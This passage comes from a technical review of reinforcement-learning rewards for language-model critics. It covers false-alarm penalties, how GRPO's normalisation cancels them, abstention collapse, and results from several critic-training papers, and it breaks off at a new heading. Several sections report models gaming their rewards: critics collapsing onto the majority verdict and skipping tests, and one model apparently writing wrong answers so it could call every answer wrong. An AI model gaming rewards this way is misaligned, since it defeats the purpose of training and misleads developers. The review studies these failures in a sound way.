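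The collapse can look like progress on the reward curve, because the model's average reward rises from below zero towards zero as it answers less often. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered, which their theory predicts can happen.

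*KARL* (2026) reports a similar problem with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions earn the highest reward in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has found many correct answers. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the rewards are identical and learning stops.

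Rewarding the critic for correct passes does not remove the danger, because the reward with λ encourages the same choices as the silence rule. Adding flawed work to the training set increases the average reward for blanket flagging, but λ must then rise to keep the same threshold, and the two changes cancel. A safer approach is to start with a small penalty and increase it as the critic improves. As long as the precision of the critic's flags is above the threshold, flagging that work brings more reward on average than passing it would. A developer can therefore wait until precision exceeds the next threshold before raising λ. This follows from the arithmetic, not from an experiment.

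*TIAR* (2026) instead varies the reward for silence with how often the model's attempts succeed. Silence earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This discourages needless silence, but the threshold stays at 50% because an attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average and silence earns 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is now the chance of success. The method therefore does not help a developer who wants a threshold of 80%. Che and colleagues' own remedy, discussed in a later section, is to make the model report its confidence every time and to apply the threshold only after training.

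### A penalty does not make the critic more perceptive

Imagine 600 programs in six groups of 100. After reading them, a critic correctly estimates the probability of a bug at 95% in one group, and at 85%, 70%, 55%, 30% and 5% in the others. In total, 340 programs are flawed and 260 are sound. If the critic follows the reward exactly, the penalty has these effects:

| λ | Threshold | Caught errors | Missed errors | False alarms | Precision | False-alarm rate |
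|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 305 | 35 | 95 | 76% | 37% |
| 1 | 67% | 250 | 90 | 50 | 83% | 19% |
| 3 | 80% | 180 | 160 | 20 | 90% | 8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 3 removes 75 false alarms and adds 125 missed errors. The critic has stopped flagging the 70% group, but it still cannot identify which 70 programs in that group have bugs.

Now suppose a second critic runs the code and can therefore sort the 200 programs in the 70% and 55% groups into 100 with a 95% chance of a bug and 100 with a 30% chance. With λ = 3, it catches 275 errors and raises 25 false alarms. It catches more errors than the first critic did with λ = 1, and raises half as many false alarms. No value of λ gives the first critic this result, because it lacks the information that the second critic gets from running the code.

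Experiments with older classifiers are consistent with this. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared three ways of handling unequal costs: resampling the training data, moving the threshold and changing the costs. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, so the methods differed in how they traded recall against false alarms.

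Elkan advises training standard classifiers on the data as they are, estimating probabilities and applying the costs afterwards. However, *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that when a model is too limited to represent the true probabilities, applying a threshold to its estimates is no longer optimal, and the best model depends on the ratio of the costs. A small critic might therefore benefit from training at its intended threshold, because its limited capacity can go towards the cases near that threshold.

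Reinforcement learning can make a critic better at telling sound work from flawed work, but a reward for accuracy alone already encourages this. A developer who sees fewer false alarms after adding a penalty should check recall before concluding that the critic has improved.

### Capping the false-alarm rate

A fixed λ sets the price of a false alarm and leaves the number of false alarms open. Some developers know the number they can accept but not the price. They can set a cap on the false-alarm rate and let training find λ. After each batch, the developer measures the rate on sound work and updates the penalty:

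new λ = old λ + step size × (measured rate − cap), but never below 0

λ rises when the false-alarm rate is above the cap and falls when it is below. This is a standard method for optimising under a constraint.

With a cap of 10%, the first critic above may raise 26 false alarms on its 260 sound programs. It raises 95 at λ = 0, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1.33, the threshold passes 70%, and the critic stops flagging the 70% group and raises only 20 false alarms. λ then falls and settles around 1.33. The second critic raises only 25 false alarms without a penalty, so its λ falls to 0. The cap thus avoids penalising a critic that already meets it, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same however much the critic improves.

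A cap can also help a critic that has come to flag too little, because λ falls when there are few false alarms. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a related correction for search agents, adjusting the abstention reward during training when the agent abstains too often or too rarely. A constraint can also set a minimum detection rate. Ferdous and colleagues cite an intrusion detector, REACT-D3QN, that enforces one through unequal penalties.

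A critic can stay under a cap on its false-alarm rate and still be wrong in a large share of its flags. If 100 of 1,000 pieces of work are flawed, a 10% cap allows false alarms on 90 of the 900 sound pieces. Even if the critic catches all 100 errors, 47% of its flags could be wrong. If λ is instead fixed at 3 and the critic's probabilities are accurate for that mix of work, every flag has at least an 80% chance of being right. So a fixed penalty suits a developer who can estimate how much harm each mistake does, and a cap suits one who can handle only a limited number of false alarms, such as a team that can investigate 20 a day.

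The measured rate is also noisy. In a batch with 64 sound pieces and a true rate of 10%, chance typically moves the measurement by almost 4 percentage points. With a large step size, λ would change in response to this noise and could rise so high that the critic stops flagging anything. The developer can average the rate over many batches and set an upper limit on λ. The developer also needs to monitor recall, because a critic that flags nothing meets any cap on false alarms.

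## Checking that the training algorithm passes the penalty on

The thresholds in the previous section assume that training pushes a critic towards the highest average reward. GRPO, which trained several of the critics described so far, rescales the rewards before using them. If the critic returns only a verdict, the rescaling cancels the false-alarm penalty, so training with λ = 3 has the same effect as training with λ = 0.

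### How GRPO uses rewards

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training on mathematical problems. The model answers each problem many times (64 in that paper), and every answer in this group receives a reward. The algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

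A critic's prompt contains a piece of work, and the group consists of several verdicts on that piece. Because the piece is either sound or flawed, the previous section's reward table gives at most two different rewards within a group, one for the right verdict and one for the wrong one.

### Why the penalty cancels

Let *a* be the reward for a right verdict, *b* the reward for a wrong one, and *q* the share of verdicts in the group that are right. The group mean is *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*), and the standard deviation is (*a* − *b*)√(*q*(1 − *q*)). A right verdict lies (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*) above the mean, and a wrong one lies *q*(*a* − *b*) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives:

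- advantage of a right verdict: √((1 − *q*)/*q*)
- advantage of a wrong verdict: −√(*q*/(1 − *q*))

The gap *a* − *b* has disappeared, and λ with it. Suppose a critic judges a sound program eight times and passes it six times:

| λ | Reward for a pass | Reward for a flag | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
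| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves the two formulas for rewards of 1 and 0. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that they hold for any two reward values, because adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged.

The closest published parallel to a false-alarm penalty is in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward for each problem by a factor that is larger when the model rarely solves it. They note that dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this factor, while only subtracting the mean preserves it. A false-alarm penalty is also a factor of this kind, since it multiplies the gap between the rewards for right and wrong verdicts by 1 + λ on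 sound work and by 1 on flawed work.

A higher λ lowers the average reward in the training log, so runs with different penalties look different even though the critic learns the same thing. Recomputing the advantages of a few recorded groups with two values of λ is a more reliable check than the reward curve. Any difference should be tiny and come from the small constant that many implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Unreadable answers are an exception. If they receive a reward of 0, they add a third reward value on sound work, so λ may have some effect early in training, while the critic still makes formatting mistakes.

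### Where the threshold ends up

The penalty is meant to change what the critic does when it is unsure. Among many pieces of work that look the same to the critic, a share *p* are flawed, and the critic flags each one with probability *f*. If the groups are large, the share of flags in each group is close to *f*.

On a flawed piece, a flag is right and has an advantage of √((1 − *f*)/*f*). On a sound piece, it is wrong and has an advantage of −√((1 − *f*)/*f*). The two are equal in size, so the average advantage of a flag is (2*p* − 1)√((1 − *f*)/*f*). By the same reasoning, the average advantage of a pass is −(2*p* − 1)√(*f*/(1 − *f*)). The gradient on *f*, which determines whether training raises or lowers the flagging probability, is the first average minus the second:

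(2*p* − 1) / √(*f*(1 − *f*))

This gradient is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, whatever the value of λ, so the threshold stays at 50%. Without the division, the gradient would be *p* − (1 + λ)(1 − *p*), which changes sign at the threshold the developer intended.

The two gradients can point in opposite directions. With λ = 3, the intended threshold is 80%, so a critic should pass work that has a 70% chance of being flawed. Without the division, the gradient is 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, and training lowers the probability of flagging. With the division, the gradient is positive, and training raises that probability until the critic flags all such work, including the 30% that is sound.

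The threshold also stays at 50% in small groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if *k* of *G* answers are right, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. This number is the same for six right verdicts and two wrong ones as for two right and six wrong. A flawed piece and a sound piece that look alike therefore produce updates of equal size on average, in opposite directions, so the critic learns the verdict that is right for the more common kind. This analysis leaves out clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can change the model.

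### Removing the division

The most direct remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this variant, Dr. GRPO, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because, they argued, the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. For a critic, removing the division also restores the penalty's effect. In the group with six passes and two flags, raising λ from 0 to 3 changes the advantages from 0.25 and −0.75 to 1 and −3.

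Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division of each answer's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues point out that this division penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. If a critic's false alarms tend to be longer than its correct flags, perhaps because arguing for a fault that isn't there takes more words, dividing by length will weaken the penalty even after the division by the standard deviation is removed.

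Evidence on the side effects of removing the standard deviation is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing it improved results when a learned model supplied noisy scores, and made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable probability. GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled. A critic trained without the division might therefore learn more slowly from work it almost always misjudges. Updates on sound work also become 1 + λ times as large, so a large λ may require a lower learning rate.

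A developer who wants to keep the advantages on a steady scale can divide them by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues note is the usual practice elsewhere in reinforcement learning. If the algorithm still subtracts each group's own mean, sound and flawed pieces share one divisor, and the ratio between them stays 1 + λ.

### Giving sound work more weight

Another remedy is to leave GRPO unchanged and show the critic each sound piece 1 + λ times as often. If 70 of 100 programs that look alike are flawed and λ is 3, the critic sees the 30 sound programs four times each, which makes 120 sound examples against 70 flawed ones. Most of the examples are now sound, so GRPO trains the critic to pass programs that look like these, as the 80% threshold requires. In general, the sound examples outnumber the flawed ones when (1 + λ)(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, which is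 the condition the penalty was meant to impose.

If a training set is half sound and half flawed work, repeating the sound work to apply λ = 3 makes the set two and a half times as large and 80% sound. Multiplying the advantages by 1 + λ in every group of verdicts on sound work, after the division, takes less compute. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) helps to explain why this works. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO and a version without the division push the model in the same direction on any given prompt, and differ only in how much weight they give that prompt. The penalty is also a weight on certain prompts, so a developer can apply it directly. Repetition does make the updates less noisy, because the critic produces fresh samples each time.

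The cancellation also makes it harder to correct for the mix of training data. When GRPO trains a critic on bare verdicts, adding more flawed programs to improve recall also makes the critic more likely to flag programs it is unsure about, and the developer cannot offset this by raising λ.

### Adding a third outcome

The penalty also affects the advantages if a group can contain three different rewards. Suppose the critic may answer "unsure" for a reward of 0, and judges a sound program eight times. It passes the program four times, abstains twice and raises two false alarms:

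| λ | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.15 | −1.68 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.43 | −1.73 |

At λ = 0, abstaining is as bad as a false alarm. At λ = 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so a false alarm is five times as bad as an abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) uses this effect to train models that answer questions. The model soon stopped abstaining almost entirely when wrong answers and abstentions both earned −1, but it kept abstaining on some questions when abstentions earned 0.

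But the training algorithm distorts the penalty. Raising λ from 3 to 10 barely changes the advantage of a false alarm in the table, which cannot fall below −1.73 in this group. Instead, it raises the advantage of an abstention, which turns positive once λ exceeds 2. Training then encourages the critic to abstain on a program it should pass.

*GradAlign* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction of the average update. In its example, a model chooses between three equally likely actions with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and GRPO samples two at a time. After the division, the update depends only on which of the two rewards was higher. The middle action is paired with the worst action as often as with the best, so its probability stays the same on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make it less likely, because its reward of 1 is below the mean of 1.33.

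Abstentions may also disappear during training. With the reward table from the previous section, a pass earns at least 0 on average, so abstaining is never the better choice. Once the critic stops abstaining, each group again has only two reward values and λ cancels. To make abstention worthwhile, the developer has to penalise both false alarms and missed errors. If the penalty for each is 3, for example, the critic does best to abstain when the probability of a fault is between 25% and 75%.

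Abstentions can also take over. Che and colleagues analysed groups in which a question-answering model abstains almost every time. Such a group contains at most one answer, whose advantage is √(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong, or ±2.65 in groups of eight. The advantage doesn't depend on the penalty, so any penalty acts like a penalty of 1. With a nominal penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but when answers are this rare, GRPO encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. When answers are more common, training discourages those that are between 50% and 82% likely to be right. Che and colleagues calculate that the two pressures balance at an answer rate that depends on the group size.

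If the critic stays silent instead of giving a "sound" verdict, the group still has only two rewards, because a flag on any one piece of work is either right or wrong. A more detailed reward can take more than two values. For example, Arbiter, the critic that Deng and colleagues trained with GRPO, earns partial credit on faulty programs for producing a test that runs, a legal input and an input that breaks the program. A penalty for missed errors therefore need not cancel out, and the critics they trained with and without this penalty differed in precision and recall.

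Adding reward terms is also risky, because the division enlarges small differences as well as shrinking large ones. Suppose all eight verdicts in a group are right, and four of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting. The bonus is then the only difference between their rewards, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the verdicts had been wrong. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in AI agents that receive a small additional reward with a coefficient λ. If the additional reward is the main source of variation in a group, λ cancels out. If other rewards vary much more, the additional reward has almost no influence. λ matters only when the additional reward and the other rewards vary by similar amounts.

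### Groups with identical rewards

If every verdict in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *BV-Blend* (2026) gives a short proof. The critic therefore learns nothing from eight correct passes, which does little harm, or from eight false alarms on the same sound program, however large the penalty. This gives the penalty the fewest chances to correct the false alarms that the critic makes most consistently. If a critic flags a particular sound program 95% of the time, 66% of groups of eight will contain only false alarms. At 99%, the figure is 92%.

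Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick used the measured success rates of the 215,608 mathematics problems in the Big-Math dataset to calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong.

Removing the division does not help, because the numerator is already zero. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that, in one run of Dr. GRPO with groups of four, 69% of the recorded groups produced no update. The model ended only 2.9 percentage points above its starting score. Giving each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, without subtracting the group mean, raised the final score by another 45.4 points. With groups of eight, the difference was much smaller (85.8% against 81.7%). For a critic, fixed advantages of +1 and −1 would put the threshold back at 50%. Using the rewards themselves as advantages would keep the penalty and still discourage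 a group of eight false alarms, but the updates would be noisier, and the paper did not test this on critics.

Some developers discard groups with identical rewards and sample others until the batch is full, a method known as dynamic sampling. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the expected effect of the rewards per sampled answer. Each update is larger but needs more samples. Dynamic sampling also doesn't correct a false alarm that the critic raises in every answer in a group, because it discards that group.

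Larger groups are more likely to contain a mixture of verdicts, but the number of samples needed rises quickly when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Bay and Yearick compare the average update from a limited group with the update from a very large one. If a model is right half the time, 11 samples are enough to reach 95% of the large-group value. If it is right 5% of the time, it needs 69.

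A developer can also change the reward so that fewer groups tie. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, which labels every step of an agent's run, with groups of four analyses. On a failed run, an analysis's main score is zero unless it identifies at least one mistaken step, so early in training all four could score zero. The researchers therefore based 30% of the reward on the overall verdict. An analysis that recognises a failed run but blames the wrong step now earns more than one that passes the run. If all four analyses pass it, they still earn the same reward and Scout learns nothing from the group.

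## What happened when critics were trained with unequal rewards

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language-model critic with and without an explicit penalty for flagging sound work. Equal rewards are common. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which trains models to detect security vulnerabilities, uses the same +1 or −1 as *SWE-Critix* for its baseline reward. The available evidence comes from related designs that penalise missed errors, reward the two correct verdicts differently, or give extra weight to flawed work. Like a false-alarm penalty, each of these should in theory move the flagging threshold, so the results show whether trained critics respond as the arithmetic predicts.

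### A critic that has to prove its flags

Deng and colleagues trained Arbiter, a critic for competitive programming. It reads a problem statement and one program that tries to solve it. It can write and run its own tests, but has no access to the contest's hidden tests or a reference solution. Each review ends with a verdict (accepted, or one of five types of failure) and a written diagnosis. If Arbiter rejects a program that compiles, it also submits a short script that prints a *counterexample*, an input on which the program should fail. A separate judge checks that the input is legal and runs the program on it.

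Deng and colleagues started from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trained it on 20,000 programs for 6,145 problems. Only 15% of these programs had passed the official tests. Nearly half of the others had scored between 76 and 99 out of 100, so their bugs were often subtle. The reward builds up as follows:

| What the critic does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes a sound program | 1.00 |
| Flags a faulty program | 0.05 |
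| Its script runs | +0.05 |
| The input is legal | +0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | +0.75 |
| The critic names the right type of failure | +0.05 |

The critic earns up to 1.00 for a flag with a working counterexample and 0.20 for a flag with a legal input that doesn't break the program. It earns an extra 0.10 for breaking a program that the official tests had accepted. Arbiter broke one such program with a 14-byte input. The program used zero to mean "no lower limit recorded", although zero was itself a legal limit. Without the counterexample, this flag would have looked like a false alarm.

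No such proof is possible for a pass, because failing to find a counterexample does not show that a program is sound. The critic can therefore earn full marks by guessing "accepted", which makes the reward unequal even without a penalty. Suppose both kinds of wrong verdict earn 0, and the critic would find a counterexample with probability *s* if the program were faulty. A flag on a faulty program then earns 0.2 + 0.8*s* on average, and the flagging threshold is 1/(1.2 + 0.8*s*). This threshold is 52% for a bug that the critic can expose 90% of the time, and rises to 78% for one that it can expose only 10% of the time.

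The mix of training data offsets this preference for passing. A critic that passed every training program would earn 0.15 on average, and one that flagged every program with a legal but useless input would earn 0.17. If half the programs were sound, passing everything would earn 0.50 and flagging everything this way would earn 0.10. A developer who copies this reward therefore needs to check it against their own training set.

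Training improved both the verdicts and the evidence for them. Verdict accuracy rose from 71.4% to 87.4% on USACO-JUDGE, a benchmark of 900 sound and faulty programs that Deng and colleagues built from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Across that benchmark and a second one, the critic broke 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6% before training. GPT-5.5, a much more expensive model, broke 81.5% without tools.

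Arbiter also helped choose among programs. When Deng and colleagues picked one of Qwen3-30B's programs at random for each LiveCodeBench problem, it was correct 66.2% of the time. When they chose from 64 programs per problem using one Arbiter review of each, the selected program was correct 82.6% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 86.3%.

The reward does not depend on the written diagnosis, so three competitive programmers checked 400 diagnoses by hand and judged 332 correct. Of the 65 incorrect ones, 37 claimed a bug in a program that had full marks and no working counterexample against it. When Arbiter had submitted a counterexample and the program compiled, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the incorrect or vacuous ones. Rewarding counterexamples therefore indirectly encourages correct diagnoses, though more than a quarter of these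 correct diagnoses came with a counterexample that failed.

### Collapse onto the common verdict

Deng and colleagues adopted the evidence requirement after a trial run in which the reward depended only on whether the accept-or-reject verdict was right. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The critic also investigated less. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per review to below one, and the share of reviews without any tool call rose from 45% to more than 70%.

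Guessing "faulty" was often rewarded because 85% of the programs in the training set were faulty. With equal rewards, a test can improve the critic's verdict only if it lowers the probability of a fault from 85% to below 50%. Testing also risks pushing the review past its token limit, in which case it earns no reward. Deng and colleagues say that the results are consistent with guessing the majority verdict. They did not repeat the experiment on balanced data, which would have separated the effect of the training mix from the effect of the reward.

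A developer who looked only at the rising reward curve would have missed the problem. It showed up in accuracy on data with a different mix and in the falling number of tool calls, which a developer can monitor without labels.

A critic that also writes the answers it judges can even make one verdict more common. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had a model answer mathematics problems and judge its own answers, but trained it only on the judgments. The model seemed to learn to write wrong answers, which is easy, and then call every answer wrong. Training it to judge a fixed set of prepared answers worked much better. When the model also earned rewards for correct answers, it no longer had an incentive to write wrong ones, and training on fresh answers worked better than training on prepared ones.

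### Penalising missed errors

A programmer model that revises its work until Arbiter accepts it will stop too early if Arbiter passes a faulty program. Deng and colleagues therefore tested a penalty λ for wrong passes. They trained two otherwise matched critics, one with λ = 0 and one with λ = 0.5, and compared them after 80 steps.

They report precision and recall for accepted programs, from which the number of each error follows. The hard part of USACO-JUDGE has 210 sound and 420 faulty programs. With λ = 0, the critic passed 76.67% of the sound programs, or 161. These made up 77.78% of its passes, so it passed 207 programs in all, 46 of them faulty. The same steps give the other rows:

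| Programs | λ | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (420 faulty, 210 sound) | 0 | 46 | 49 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 31 | 78 |
| Easy (180 faulty, 90 sound) | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 0 | 15 |

On the hard programs, the penalty removed 15 missed errors and added 29 false alarms. The false-alarm rate rose from 23% to 37%, and overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.7%. The rise in false alarms is too large to be explained by the choice of test programs, but the fall in missed errors is borderline. Each setting had only one training run, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of either change.

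Deng and colleagues kept λ = 0 for the final critic because Arbiter also selects among finished programs, where a false alarm can discard the correct one. They treat the comparison as evidence about the direction of the trade-off and don't consider either setting best for every use.

The training algorithm did pass this penalty on. Deng and colleagues subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by its standard deviation, so the cancellation described in the previous section could not occur. With the same assumptions as before, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1/(1.7 + 0.8*s*):

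| Chance of exposing the bug (*s*) | Threshold with λ = 0 | Threshold with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 56% |
| 50% | 63% | 48% |
| 90% | 52% | 41% |

The penalised critic flagged a net 44 more hard programs, of which 15 (34%) were faulty. Faulty programs were more common in training than in this test, and correcting for that with Elkan's formula raises the 34% to about 59%. If the critic follows its reward, the share of faulty programs among those it newly flags should lie between the old and new thresholds. The corrected figure does in the first two rows, which are the relevant ones because a critic that is still unsure has usually not found a counterexample. This agreement is encouraging, but it rests on 44 programs and assumes that training and test differ only in their proportion of faulty programs.

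Further training shifted the balance between missed errors and false alarms about as much as the penalty did. The finished Arbiter, trained with λ = 0 for many more steps, missed about 28 errors and raised about 69 false alarms on the hard programs. Its accuracy was 84.5%, almost the same as at step 80, but it flagged programs much more readily. In another run without the penalty, the share of faulty programs that the critic passed fell from 17.7% at step 79 to 11.3% at step 179. The shift may occur because *s* rises as the critic gets better at breaking programs, so flags earn more reward and the threshold falls. A developer who chooses a penalty early in training should measure both kinds of error again at the end.

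The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the programs under review. The finished critic rejected 33% of the correct programs on the hard part of USACO-JUDGE and 11% of the correct programs that Qwen3-30B wrote for the selection tests. When it guided GPT-OSS-120B's revisions, it rejected 2.8% of the correct versions.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports a second experiment with a heavier penalty for accepting wrong answers. Its verifier supplies rewards to a model that generates answers. With equal rewards, the verifier kept accepting many wrong answers. With the heavier penalty, its false-positive ratio, which here measures missed errors, fell to about 0.6, a change in the same direction as Arbiter's. This alone does not show better judgment, because a critic that rejected every answer would also miss no errors.

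### Different rewards for the two right verdicts

Yang and colleagues tested their rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered mathematics problems and then wrote several critiques of an answer, which they call second-order rollout. In the standard version, a right verdict earned 0.7 whether the answer was correct or not. By the earlier formula, a critic that earns 0.8 for catching an error and 0.6 for accepting a correct answer should flag an answer when the chance that it is wrong is above 43%. Swapping the two rewards raises that threshold to 57%.

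Of the reward schemes tested, the swapped version is the closest to a false-alarm penalty. Its reward for a correct pass is 0.8 higher than for a false alarm, and its reward for a caught error is 0.6 higher than for a missed one. The reward table with λ gives the same 4-to-3 ratio when λ is one third.

Both critics moved in the expected direction. Yang and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, so precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the critic passes. Rewarding caught errors more raised precision and lowered recall, so a smaller share of the passed answers were wrong, but the critic raised more false alarms. Rewarding correct passes more had the opposite effect. The paper plots these shifts without stating their size, so a developer cannot tell from it how many false alarms λ = 1/3 would remove. It plots the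 same comparison for several test sets, but the same trained models were used for all of them, so agreement between the test sets does not rule out chance differences between training runs.

It is also unclear how much the unequal rewards affected the critic's training. Yang and colleagues used GRPO and do not mention changing the step that divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If each group had contained only critiques of one answer, this division would have cancelled the difference between 0.6 and 0.8, and both critics would have kept a threshold of 50%. But they report putting answers and critiques in the same group. Answers earn 1 or 0, so such a group has three reward values, and the division only partly cancels the difference.

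Suppose a group contains five answers, two of them correct, and five critiques, three with the right verdict. If the reward is 0.8 for a caught error and 0.6 for a correct pass, the advantage of a right verdict exceeds that of a wrong one by 1.48 when the critiques judge a correct answer and by 1.80 when they judge a wrong answer. The threshold is then 45%, close to the intended 43%. The mechanism can therefore explain the result if the grouping worked as described, but if "the same group" only meant the same training batch, the shifts need another explanation.

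The experiment in which Yang and colleagues gave a larger reward for the rarer verdict somewhat supports the first reading. Its reward ratio of 9 to 1 early in training corresponds to λ = 8. As the share of correct answers rose towards 45%, the equivalent λ would have fallen to about 0.2.

With these rewards, the critic was 77.4% accurate on test sets in which half the items were correct, compared with 74.9% for equal rewards on the same kind of data. Accuracy improved on all five sets. If cancellation had been complete, the two results would have differed only by chance. Yang and colleagues report only accuracy for this comparison, so we don't know how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Training on balanced data gave an accuracy of 78.6%.

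### When a flag has to identify the fault

Some reward schemes set a stricter standard for reporting a flaw than for reporting none. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B as a critic to find security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Their data paired each vulnerable function with a patched version from which that vulnerability had been removed. GPT-4.1-mini compared the critic's analysis with the public record of the vulnerability. A correct judgment earned 0.6 and a wrong one lost 0.6, with up to 0.4 more for the location and the explanation. On vulnerable code, the critic had to identify the actual vulnerability, and reporting an unrelated one counted as a miss. On patched code, it only had to avoid reporting the vulnerability that the patch removed.

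This makes reward easier to earn on patched code. In a revised version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that when they used plain GRPO and rewarded the critic for naming the right category of vulnerability, it learned to call all code safe. Safe and vulnerable code were equally common in the data, so the critic had settled on the verdict that was easiest to get right rather than the most common one.

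To counter this, Li and colleagues multiply every reward and penalty on vulnerable code by a weight *w* above 1. For a bare verdict, this sets the flagging threshold at 1/(1 + *w*), or 33% for a weight of 2 and 25% for a weight of 3. They also drop the division by the standard deviation, so that the weight affects the critic's training. Their published equations apply the weight twice, to the rewards and in the training objective. If the code does the same, a weight of 2 acts like a weight of 4 and the threshold is 20%, so anyone reusing a weight should check the implementation first.

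When the weight was low, the critic missed many vulnerabilities. A moderate weight raised recall substantially and kept precision stable. When the weight was too high, the critic raised many more false alarms, and both precision and accuracy fell.

The paper shows these results in a chart, but a separate comparison gives accuracy and F1 with and without the weight. Half of the test functions are vulnerable, so recall and the false-alarm rate can be calculated from those two numbers. Li and colleagues also tested a second weight, which gives more reward on functions that the critic usually misjudges:

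| Weights used | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4% | 52% | 33% |
| Vulnerable code | 65.7% | 67% | 36% |
| Hard functions | 60.7% | 50% | 29% |
| Both | 68.3% | 76% | 39% |

Giving more weight to vulnerable code raised recall by 15 points and false alarms by only 3. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a critic with the sensitivity in the first row could reach 67% recall just by lowering its threshold, but it would then raise false alarms on 48% of the patched functions. Here, the critic's sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.5 to 0.8. The extra weight probably helped it learn what vulnerabilities look like, because without it the easy rewards on patched code dominated training. The earlier argument that a penalty does not improve a critic's sensitivity applies to a critic that already makes the best use of its information, and this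 one was still learning.

The false-alarm rates are lower than a user would experience, because they exclude reports of a different, nonexistent vulnerability in patched code. Even so, the final critic reported the removed vulnerability in 39% of the patched functions. If only one function in twenty were vulnerable, about 9% of the critic's reports, counted this way, would be correct.

Li and colleagues also tested the critic on 31 new pairs from 2025, with eight attempts at each. It judged both versions correctly in 75 of the 248 attempts, compared with 39 for the untrained model. But it also reported the vulnerability in both versions 71 times, up from 26, so after training it raised more false alarms on repaired code as well as finding more vulnerabilities.

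In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same imbalance in critics that mark unsupported passages in a text. If the text has no unsupported passages, the critic gets a reward of 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything. If it has some, the reward is the F1 score for the overlap between the critic's marks and those of human annotators, so a critic that finds the right sentence but marks too much of it loses part of the reward. During training with GRPO, the critic increasingly marked nothing, and its recall fell while its precision stayed high.

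Su and colleagues saw that a smaller reward for clean text would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. They kept the division and then halved the advantages on clean text. This is the weighting method from the previous section, applied in the opposite direction from a false-alarm penalty. For a bare verdict, it would put the threshold at 33%.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, average recall over three tasks rose from 47.3% to 51.2%, while precision fell from 64.9% to 62.9%. The average F1 score rose from 54.2% to 55.9%, although F1 fell slightly on summaries. A weight applied after the division can therefore change a critic's behaviour. No one has yet tested whether doubling the advantages on clean work would reduce false alarms as smoothly.

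### When an unnecessary change costs nothing

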